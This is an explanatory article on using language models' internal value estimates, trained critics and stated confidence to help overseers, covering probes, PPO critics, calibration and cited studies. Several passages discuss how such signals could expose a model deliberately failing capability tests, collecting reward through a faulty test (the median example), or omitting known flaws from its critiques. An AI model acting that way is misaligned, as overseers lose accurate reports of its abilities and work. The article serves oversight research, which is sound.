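# Reading a model's own value estimates as an oversight signal

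## What is a value estimate, and why might a language model carry one?

A value estimate is a prediction of future reward. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a numerical score (the reward) for the outcome, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers use it to train large language models on mathematics, programming and longer tasks in which the model operates other software. A person, another model or a set of automatic tests scores each response. After many rounds of training, the model may have come to estimate its chances of scoring well as it works.

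That estimate could help people who supervise such models. An overseer normally has only the model's text to go on, and text can mislead. If a model fails a test of dangerous skills, but its internal estimate of answering correctly stays high until it writes the wrong answer, the overseer has reason to suspect deliberate failure. Other mismatches might reveal a model that collects reward through a flaw in the grader, or one that works to satisfy its grader rather than its user. These uses all require that the estimate exists and that the overseer knows what it measures.

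### Policy, reward and value

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes this in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state, s, is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action, a, is the next token. The policy, π(a|s), is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token in that state, so the model itself is the policy. The reward is the grader's score. For most of the tasks relevant here, it arrives once, at the end of a complete response (a rollout), and is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

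The value of a state, V(s), is the average reward from that point on if the current policy keeps writing. With a pass/fail grader, that is simply the probability of passing. The textbook definition also shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, but work on language models usually leaves this out. The action value, Q(s,a), is the same average given that the next token is a. The difference between the two is the advantage:

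A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the token is better than what the policy would do on average from the same state. In a language model, an action changes the state in a completely predictable way, by adding a token to the end of the text, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) build this property into their formal account in *From r to Q*. As long as no reward arrives midway, the action value of a token therefore equals the value of the text with that token attached. Anyone who could read V after every token could also see which tokens helped and which did harm.

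For example, a developer might give a model one programming problem and sample eight rollouts, six of which pass the tests. The estimated value of the prompt is then 6/8 = 0.75. Each passing rollout earned 1, so its advantage is +0.25, and each failing rollout earned 0, so its advantage is −0.75. Training then raises the probability of each success a little and lowers the probability of each failure more strongly, because failure was less expected. If only one rollout in eight had passed, its advantage would have been +0.875. An estimate from eight samples is rough: the standard error at 0.75 is about 0.15, so the true pass rate could easily be 0.6 or 0.9.

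The raw reward already separates passes from failures, but subtracting a baseline from it makes the training updates less noisy. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard reason for subtracting the value. The subtraction doesn't change the average direction of the updates, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the particular response being judged. The value function is close to the best baseline available, but nobody knows it exactly, so every training method needs some way to estimate it.

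### With a critic and without one

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate value. In the set-up that Xiao and Zhu describe, the critic is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next-token prediction. At each position in a response, training pulls the critic's prediction for the current state towards the reward just received plus its own prediction for the next state. The critic is typically as large as the policy (*PVPO*, 2025), and Choi and colleagues estimate that this roughly doubles the cost of training.

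Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. The trainer samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, as in the example of the eight rollouts. The usual formula, which *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) gives in full, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the example's +0.25 and −0.75 become about +0.58 and −1.73. Removing the critic has a drawback, because a group average cannot assign credit within a response, as *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) notes. Every token in a passing rollout receives the same advantage, including the tokens of a mistake that the model later corrected.

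PPO trains a network to output value estimates, which an overseer can read if the developer keeps that network. A model trained with GRPO has no such output. In the example, the trainer measured the 0.75 from outside the model by running the grader eight times, and an overseer who has no grader when the model is in use cannot repeat that measurement.

Every pairing of a policy with a grader has a value at every state, whether or not anything computes it, much as every coin has a probability of landing heads. A model *carries* a value estimate only if something in its internal computation approximates that value.

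### How to look for an estimate inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. A probe is a small predictor, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to recover some quantity from these numbers. To build a probe for value, a researcher collects many rollouts, stores their hidden states, labels each rollout as pass or fail, and fits the probe to the labels. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used a slightly more complex probe, a two-layer network, as a step toward looking for individual neurons that carry the signal. They evaluated the probe at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

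The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the six passes and two failures make twelve pairs of one pass and one failure. If the probe gives the passing rollout the higher number in ten of them, its AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's outputs, so a probe that outputs 0.99 for every pass and 0.98 for every failure has a perfect score, even though its outputs are useless as probabilities. Calibration is a separate property that measures how well the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. An overseer who wants to set an alarm at a fixed threshold needs both good ranking and good calibration.

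A second method finds a direction in the hidden states by subtraction. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) defines value as the likelihood that the model's ongoing strategy will achieve its goals. The researchers looked for it in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They produced 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a secret criterion, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part, so the researchers could decide when the player would discover the rule. They then took the first paragraph after the discovery, averaged Qwen's hidden states over the tokens that follow the dash, and subtracted the average over the tokens that precede it. They averaged these differences over the conversations to get the value axis. On 25 criteria not used to build it, the axis separated "before"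 tokens from "after" tokens with an AUROC above 0.95.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, even in the held-out conversations. A direction that only tracked position might also do well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may include components specific to how they built it. Stronger evidence has to come from tasks that don't resemble the guessing game.

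Even a probe that works everywhere establishes only that the information is there for an outsider to recover. The model might make no use of it. Steering is the test for that. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model is running,

h ← h + α·v

where v is the direction scaled to length one and α sets the strength, and then watches how the behaviour changes. If pushing towards high value makes the model press on with its approach and pushing towards low value makes it stop and reconsider, the direction has a causal part in what the model does.

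### Does a good policy imply a value function?

There is a theoretical argument that a capable model ought to contain value information, and it starts from a variant of reinforcement learning in which the policy earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The best policy under these terms, the soft-optimal policy, obeys an exact formula:

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Here τ, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus, and V is a "soft" value that counts the bonus along with the reward. The formula derives behaviour from values, but it can also be used to infer values from behaviour. This suggests that a policy that puts the right probabilities on its tokens has, in effect, estimated how much better each token is than the alternatives. It is hard to see how it could do that without predicting, to some degree, how things will turn out. Xu and colleagues use the relation in this way,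 and rightly present it "as motivation, not as rigorous proof".

If a state has two possible tokens with action values of 0.8 and 0.6, and the temperature is 0.1, the formula gives them probabilities of about 88% and 12%. In a much worse state, where the same tokens are worth 0.3 and 0.1, the probabilities don't change, because subtracting 0.5 from every action value lowers V by 0.5 but leaves the difference between the tokens unchanged. The policy is therefore identical in both states, even though the model will probably succeed in the first and fail in the second. An overseer wants to know the level of these values, but the policy determines only the differences between them.

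Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved the extent of this freedom in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They studied the reverse of training, which is working out the rewards behind a given policy. For any soft-optimal policy and any value function, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal and gives it those values. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy determines n × (k − 1) of them, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one, and n remain free, one value for each state. Their proof covers tasks that go on forever, with discounting, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to tasks of fixed length.

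A defender of the argument can reply that a language model's rewards are known to be zero until the end of the response, which rules out most of the invented value functions. The equations of Rafailov and colleagues support this reply. They imply that, when no reward arrives before the end, the change in value from one token to the next equals a constant times the log of the ratio between the trained policy's probability for the token and the model's probability for it before training. Comparing an exactly soft-optimal policy with the model before training would therefore show every rise and fall in value along a response, but not the starting value. For example, the starting value cancels out of every comparison in direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses to one prompt. Someone who also knew the true reward of one finished response could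 solve for the starting value, but that reward is information from outside the policy.

The theorem describes an exactly soft-optimal policy, and no actual language model is one. The V in the formula belongs to that ideal policy, whereas an overseer cares about the actual model's success rate, mistakes included. Also, a quantity that can be calculated from a model's outputs may not be present in its hidden states in a readable form. Rafailov and colleagues show that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for *some* reward. Because this is true of every language model, good or bad, it is not evidence that a particular model tracks its chance of success.

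The training signal doesn't directly train the model to estimate value either. Reinforcement learning subtracts the average reward for a prompt from the reward of each rollout, so every advantage is zero whether all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail.

Training may still push a model indirectly toward carrying a value estimate. In a long solution, a model sometimes has to choose between carrying on and starting again. The level of the estimate matters there, because whether to abandon a half-finished proof depends on how likely it is to succeed. A model that detected its falling chances could change course in time and earn more reward, which is roughly the role that Jiang and colleagues have in mind for their axis. A value estimate would therefore be useful on some tasks, but the mathematics doesn't require one, so whether a given model has one is an empirical question.

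### What prediction alone might produce

The other reason to expect a value estimate comes from pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, a language model spends most of its training predicting the next token of text that people wrote, and much of that text records people trying to do things. A programmer's account of a bug continues differently after a fix that worked ("finally") than after one that failed ("same error"). A student's proof that has gone wrong is likely to contain a "wait" at some point. A model can predict such text better if it keeps track of whether the effort is going well.

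Some evidence fits this picture. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of claims about feeling-like states in language models, describes a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read stories about 171 different emotions. They found a direction for each emotion, and the main dimension along which these directions varied matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (a correlation of 0.81). The researchers hypothesize that each direction becomes active according to how relevant its emotion is to "processing the present context and predicting upcoming text". Joy and desperation in stories have a lot to do with how well the characters' plans are going, though an emotion is different from a probability of success.

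*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) comes closer to identifying a value estimate in the strict sense. Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to navigate a maze designed to have no pleasant or unpleasant associations, then extracted one direction for rewarded paths and one for punished paths. The two directions were nearly opposite. Steering with the punishment direction on tasks unrelated to the maze caused uncertainty, refusals and excessive backtracking. Steering had the same effects in models that had never been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had recruited an existing representation of how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

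This is better evidence that an estimate exists than anything in the soft-optimality argument, but an estimate with this origin may track the prospects of anyone in the text, since any of them may matter for predicting the next token. Sofroniew and colleagues found no separate set of emotion directions for the AI assistant. The same directions served for the assistant, the user and characters in a story. A model that is writing a good summary of a doomed polar expedition might therefore give a low reading. Williams similarly objects that experiments in this line of work do not cleanly separate a state of the model from one that the model attributes to someone else or plays as a role.

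Prediction need not be the only source of a value estimate. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether their axis comes from pre-training or later training, but they did measure it on 55,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Readings were high for narrow requests to extract information and low for politically sensitive questions. This pattern was absent in the base model, before post-training, so later training seems to have changed what counts as going well.

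### Three estimates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a probe finds something that rises when a model is about to succeed. Even in a single programming task, "succeed" can mean three different things.

A user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 the median is 2.5, the average of the two middle numbers, but whoever wrote the automatic tests mistakenly entered 2 as the expected result. A model that has seen the tests can write the correct function and fail, or write one that returns the lower of the two middle numbers and pass.

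| What the function returns for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Is it correct? | Reward | Goal met, if the goal is a true median | Goal met, if the goal is to pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Yes | 0 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | 1 | No | Yes |

A *correctness estimate* is a reading of whether the answer is right. It should be high for the first function and low for the second, regardless of the test results. Where checking is expensive, an overseer would use it to decide which answers a human expert should review. It would also be useful in capability tests, where a model deserves a closer look if it gives wrong answers and its correctness estimates for them are low.

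A *grader-reward estimate* is a reading of whether the grader will give reward, deserved or not. Here it should be low for 2.5 and high for 2. It is mainly useful when compared with an estimate of correctness. When the expected reward is high and the estimated correctness is low, the model may be exploiting a flaw in the tests. The opposite combination suggests that the tests are failing good work.

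A *goal-success estimate* is a reading of whether the model will achieve the goal it is pursuing in this context. If the model is trying to give the user a working median function, the reading should correlate with correctness. If it is trying to satisfy the tests, the reading should correlate with reward. Because the estimate depends on the model's goal, it is the most informative of the three about the model's aims, but it is also the hardest to interpret, since the overseer does not know the goal in advance. It can also differ from both of the others. A model that is underperforming on purpose meets its goal by writing an incorrect function that fails the tests, so its goal-success estimate could be high throughout.

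Researchers have used the word "value" for all three. Xu and colleagues use it for the probability that the model, continuing from a partial response, will reach a correct answer. Choi and colleagues, whose probe serves as a training baseline, mean the expected reward from an automatic verifier. Jiang and colleagues mean success at the model's goals. On a mathematics problem with a sound answer key, all three definitions give every rollout the same label, because the correct answer earns the reward and is also what the prompt asked for. A probe trained only on such problems could therefore be tracking any of the three, and testing it on more of them cannot show which, even if the AUROC is high. Finding out requires tasks where the labels differ, such as the faulty median test.

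## What can a separately trained critic tell an overseer?

The easiest value estimate to find is the one that PPO trains its critic to output at every token. This training determines what the estimate is supposed to mean and limits what an overseer can conclude from it.

### How a critic learns its numbers

The critic's value estimate comes from a value head, a final layer that multiplies the last hidden state by a learned vector and adds a constant. Developers can put this head on a separate copy of the model or on the policy itself, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as common in training on human preferences. A head on the policy reads the same hidden states that produce the next token, much as a probe does, although training the head can also change those states. A separate critic has its own weights, so its output can reflect a mistake that leaves no trace in the policy,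 or miss one that does.

Training is a regression. In the set-up that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, describe, the critic makes a prediction at every token of a response, and training shrinks the squared distance between each prediction and the final reward R:

loss = average over tokens of (V(s) − R)²

The critic is trained to predict 1 at every token of a passing response and 0 at every token of a failing one. The average of a mixture of ones and zeros is the prediction that minimizes squared error, so over many continuations of one passage the best prediction is the pass rate, which is the value. But the critic is usually trained on only one continuation of a passage, so it has to generalize from similar text.

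A critic predicts how well one particular policy will finish a partial answer. It is easily confused with a reward model, which scores a finished response in place of a human judge and gives the same text the same score whoever wrote it. A third kind of model, the process reward model, scores the individual steps of a solution. Its training labels come from people or from sampled continuations, though *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer versions need only the final outcomes.

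A critic estimates how likely the policy is to succeed from a given point, so its value can differ from a process reward model's score for whether a step is correct. If a proof step contains a sign error, the process reward model should score it low, but the critic's value may rightly stay at 0.7 if the policy usually rechecks its signs. When the policy has written correct opening lines for a problem far beyond its ability, the step scores should be high and the critic's value low. The two signals are less distinct when the step labels come from sampling, because a step then counts as good if continuations from it tend to succeed. Such a label is itself a value estimate for the model that wrote the continuations.

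### How accurate are the numbers?

Wang and colleagues tested a PPO critic during mathematical training of Qwen3-8B-Base. They cut responses at nine points, sampled 128 continuations from each, and measured how often these succeeded. Then they checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the measured success rate from one point to the next. It did 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance. In one response, the model correctly derived sin²x = 0 and then wrote that x = 0 was the only solution. The measured success rate fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

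Measurement noise doesn't explain this. In a separate comparison with the policy held fixed, the researchers kept only the changes that were clearly larger than the noise, and a standard critic still got just 51.19% of the directions right.

Their own critic does slightly better by using a consequence of Bayes' rule:

log-odds of V after the token = log-odds of V before it + log [P(token | pass) / P(token | fail)]

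If the chance of passing is 50% and the next token is four times as likely in passing continuations as in failing ones, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1 and the value rises to 0.8. The new critic outputs one such increment per token and adds them up. It reached 53.94% in the fixed-policy comparison. Policies trained with it scored 8.4 points higher on mathematics than policies trained with ordinary PPO, so a slightly better critic may improve training considerably. But 54% is too low to be much use to an overseer who wants to find the step where a solution went wrong.

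The level of the estimate might still be informative even where changes in it are not. *Start Classifying* (2026) compares critics' predictions with success rates measured from 256 continuations of partial answers to competition problems. The standard critic was too optimistic about answers that were likely to fail, which is where an overseer most needs an accurate warning. Its average prediction for responses that failed was about 0.60. An alternative critic, which spreads its prediction over 101 bins between the lowest and highest possible values and learns by classification, reduced calibration error by 18.4% and lowered the average prediction on failures to about 0.46. However, the average on successes also fell, from 0.77 to 0.54, so the gap between the two averages shrank from about 0.18 to 0.08 even though calibration improved.

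Making the critic bigger doesn't seem to make its predictions more accurate. Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, ten times at each size. The error was about the same at every size and varied widely between repetitions. They offer an explanation from complexity theory. A critic that outputs its number in one pass can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation, and theorists have constructed tasks whose values probably require more. Those tasks are worst cases, so the theory makes the result less surprising but doesn't prove that it had to happen.

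*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces Decoupled Value Policy Optimization, which trains a value model on existing preference data and freezes it before the policy starts to learn. The data consist of scored responses from several models. The value model also receives sample answers from the policy in question, to indicate how that policy behaves. With Llama 3 8B, the value model scored 68.1 on held-out data, against 60.6 for a critic trained alongside the policy. On prompts from a different dataset, the scores were 63.3 and 57.5.

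A frozen critic is attractive to an overseer because it does not change during training, so any drift in its readings must come from changes in the responses. Huang and colleagues call their model "policy-agnostic", arguing that in open-ended tasks the reward depends on the answer and not on which policy produced it. That is true of a finished answer, but the value of a half-finished one, by definition, depends on which policy finishes it. The researchers also acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail if conditions change too much, and that the model may inherit biases from the preference data.

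### Reading critics in game-playing agents

Researchers studied critics closely in video games before language models, because in a game anyone can see what the value responds to. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is for collecting a coin at the end of the level. One network produced both the policy and the value, which amounted to the chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

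The researchers traced the value to the objects in the picture that raised or lowered it. Once, it jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. The researchers then tested their interpretation by editing the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the failure rate from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other failures hardly changed. This predicted effect is much better evidence than a plausible picture, although the blindness was only partial, since the original agent failed 32.20% of the time when the buzzsaws were invisible.

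In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a version of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored it. The critic's value estimates were wrong too. Across 950 images, they were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

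But the critic and the policy had gone wrong in different ways. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's value peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases. Someone who took the critic's output for the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. This is the clearest evidence that a critic is not the policy's own estimate. The evidence is from small agents that play from images, but PPO also trains a language model's policy and critic on different objectives, so they could differ in the same way.

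In an exploratory project described on the forum LessWrong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value inside the policy network of agents that played Pong. The agents had a separate value network, or critic. One player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, so a value probe should give opposite numbers for the same position seen from the two sides. The researchers trained probes to meet that condition without any labels. The probes had some success in the late layers of the critic. In the policy network, they detected which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, both of which also reverse between the players. Only probes trained on the critic's outputs found value in the policy network.

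This is weak evidence that the policy carried a value estimate. Dumas and colleagues say they did not quantify how well the probes matched either the actual rewards or the critic. The critic's values were also a poor signal to learn from, since they were mostly even until the ball had already passed a player.

### Critics that write

A critic can also describe in words what is wrong with an answer, so a person can check the complaint. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to summarize passages, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques of it. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Because one model did all three tasks, the researchers could also test whether it states the flaws it can recognize.

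To measure this, they sampled two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first used the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was flawed. The second used the model's written critiques, with a person judging how severe the stated flaws were. If the yes/no judgement picks better answers, the model has information that is missing from its critiques. The yes/no judgement did pick better answers for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better for addition and a set of reading questions. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same size in larger models.

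Saunders and colleagues warn against reading too much into a gap between a model's yes/no judgements of answers and its critiques of them. A judgement might rely on a clue such as a careless labeller's writing style, in which case the model would have no specific flaw to report. Still, on some tasks a model's critiques leave out information that its yes/no probabilities contain, and an overseer who reads only the critiques will miss it. The yes/no probability is a simple estimate of correctness, closely related to the confidence a model states when asked.

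OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used PPO to train the critic to score well with it. The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to check, so a critique could not rank highly on style alone. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than the model alone and caught similar numbers of bugs.

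The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they showed the critique to a reviewer, who lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did so in 6%. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. But the exercise turned up hundreds of errors in the kind of data developers use to decide what to reward.

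Shan and colleagues train a critic that writes an analysis of a partial solution, then scores its chance of success from 0 to 10. The critic's prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate. In training, the critic earns 1 − (r − v)², where v is its prediction and r is the actual reward. On average, this is highest when v equals the true probability of success.

| Measure | Critic that writes first | Comparison |
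|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error against measured success rates | 0.051 | 0.129 for GPT-5 with the same prompt |
| Picks the best of 8 possible next passages | 33.2% | 20.4% for a standard critic, 12.5% for guessing |

These critics improved steadily with size, unlike the standard ones. GPT-5 did worse than a critic built on an 8-billion-parameter model, even though GPT-5 is far more capable. Shan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5's lack of information about the policy. Predicting how often a particular small model recovers from its mistakes is a different skill from judging a partial proof.

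In one example, when the solution wrongly dismisses a valid answer, the critic's value drops from 0.6 to 0.1 and its written analysis identifies the mistake. This gives an overseer an explanation to check as well as a number. But training rewards only the accuracy of the number and a readable format, so the number may not be based on the written analysis. The method also uses about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

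### A critic predicts what the grader pays

A value critic learns from recorded reward, including any mistakes in it. In the earlier example, a faulty test lists 2 as the expected median of 1, 2, 3, 4. A critic trained on that test should learn to give a low value to the correct function, which returns 2.5, and a high value to the wrong one. Its values would then predict the grader's reward accurately but be misleading as estimates of correctness.

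Even without mistakes, reward often includes more than correctness. A critic used in training on human preferences also predicts the penalty for moving too far from the original model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. In *Start Classifying*'s experiments with software tools, the reward included a bonus that grew with the number of turns, so a rising value might partly mean that the model was about to use a tool again.

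A critic estimates the chance of success if the current policy continues, which can differ from what the policy is able to do. If a policy deliberately fails certain problems throughout training, the critic learns to predict failure on them, and its low value is correct. It would give the same low value for a policy that could not solve the problems.

The best reply is that an overseer also needs an estimate of the grader's reward, and a critic is the natural way to get one. The overseer can compare it with a correctness estimate from another source, such as an expert, a written critique that someone has checked, or a probe trained on problems with reliable answers. As with the median function, a mismatch would point to a faulty test or to a model that exploits one. Running the tests would measure the reward more directly, but the critic can predict it before the response is finished, even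 where there are no tests to run.

This comparison requires an independent estimate of correctness, because one fitted to the same faulty labels would repeat the critic's error. The two estimates must also differ by a lot. Shan and colleagues' standard critic had a mean squared error of 0.067 on familiar problems, or a typical error of about 0.26. A gap of 0.2 on one response is within that typical error, but a gap of 0.8 is worth investigating.

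The critic is harder to rely on for unfamiliar responses. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and the reward with it, the critic they studied kept giving high values near the wall, so its output no longer tracked even the grader. An overseer who still has the grader can detect this by sampling continuations and scoring them. Without the grader, the overseer can't tell from the critic's values alone that they have become unreliable.

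## Can a model say how likely it is to succeed?

The simplest way to get a language model's estimate of its own chance of success is to ask for it. This doesn't require a critic or access to hidden states, so anyone who can prompt the model can try it.

### Three ways of asking

An overseer can let the model answer a question and then ask for a percentage. Researchers call the result verbal confidence.

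A second method uses the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to the token "True". This probability, P(True), is more precise than a written verdict, because a model might write "True" about two answers while giving the word a probability of 0.95 in one case and 0.6 in the other. However, many commercial developers don't reveal these probabilities to outsiders.

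The third method is to ask for a forecast before the model attempts the task. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". This is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated without reference to any particular answer. Of the three methods, this comes closest to estimating the value of a prompt, because it covers all the answers the model might write, while P(True) and a percentage given afterwards concern one finished answer.

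The wording of the question also matters. "Is this function correct?" asks the model to estimate whether the code is correct, while "Will it pass the tests?" asks it to estimate the reward the grader will give. Most experiments, though, score both estimates against the same answer key.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Suppose a model forecasts its chance of passing each of ten programming tasks and then attempts them all.

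| Forecast | Tasks | Passed | Pass rate | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.84 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 2 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.16 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins and measures the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the actual pass rate. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the forecasts:

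ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.22

Every forecast is too high, so this is also the model's overconfidence, which is its average forecast (72%) minus its pass rate (50%).

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. Here it is (0.84 + 1.16 + 0.32) / 10 = 0.232. If the true chance of passing is p and the model's forecast is q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when q equals p, so a model gets its best expected score by forecasting the true probability.

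A model that forecast 50% for every task would have an ECE of zero, since half the tasks passed, but its forecasts would not distinguish one task from another. Its AUROC would be 0.5, against 0.78 for the forecasts in the table. Its Brier score would be 0.25, slightly worse than their 0.232, because that score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate passes from failures. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. Overconfident and underconfident forecasts in the same bin can cancel out.

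An overseer who knew these pass rates could read 90% as 75%, 70% as 50%, and 40% as 0%. On the same ten tasks, that would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.175, but leave the AUROC at 0.78.

### Why training makes models overconfident

Early results were encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose as it should when the prompt contained a relevant source document or a hint. P(IK) partly generalized to new kinds of task, but it was poorly calibrated on them.

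In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after post-training. The pre-trained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match worse. This makes sense because pretraining penalizes a model for assigning the wrong probabilities to the next token, while reinforcement learning with a pass/fail grader gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer.

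Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that pass/fail grading rewards guessing over answering "I don't know". Answering "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Among the tests the researchers reviewed from popular leaderboards, only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human preferences can reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is right.

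### Rewarding calibration

The obvious remedy is to make the stated confidence part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer and a confidence q, and rewarded it with

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It might seem that a model could play safe by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero. That earns exactly 0. An answer with a probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, earns p² on average, so the best strategy is to give the likeliest answer and an honest probability.

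This depends on the penalty having a limit. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, an answer with even odds of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose.

On questions that require combining facts from several documents, ordinary pass/fail training left the model with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which means its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward brought these to 0.03 and 0.69, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training). On mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On six datasets unlike the first training set, the ECE averaged 0.21 with the calibration reward, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. This is a large improvement,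 but the model still needs checking on unfamiliar tasks because its stated confidence is off by an average of 21 points.

Like a critic, a model trained this way learns to predict the grader's mistakes. For example, Damani and colleagues counted an answer to the document questions as correct only if it matched the key exactly.

### Forecasts by recent models

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, on tasks it had a 50% chance of solving. The average forecasts stayed above 50% even after the models had seen their own failures. But some, notably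 the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to decline more contracts and made much more money.

Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated forecast may differ from whatever guides its decisions. But they found that the models accepted and declined contracts roughly as a rational agent would if it believed the forecasts. This is some evidence that the forecasts reflect more than a habit of sounding confident.

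In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied longer software tasks, where a model edits several files to fix a problem. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt. For all three models tested, forecasts made beforehand were slightly better at ranking the tasks by chance of success than reviews made afterwards, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. On one task in a web browser's code, the first forecast was 45%, because the model would have to find the exact name of a setting without a reference. The reviewer gave 82% after reading a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

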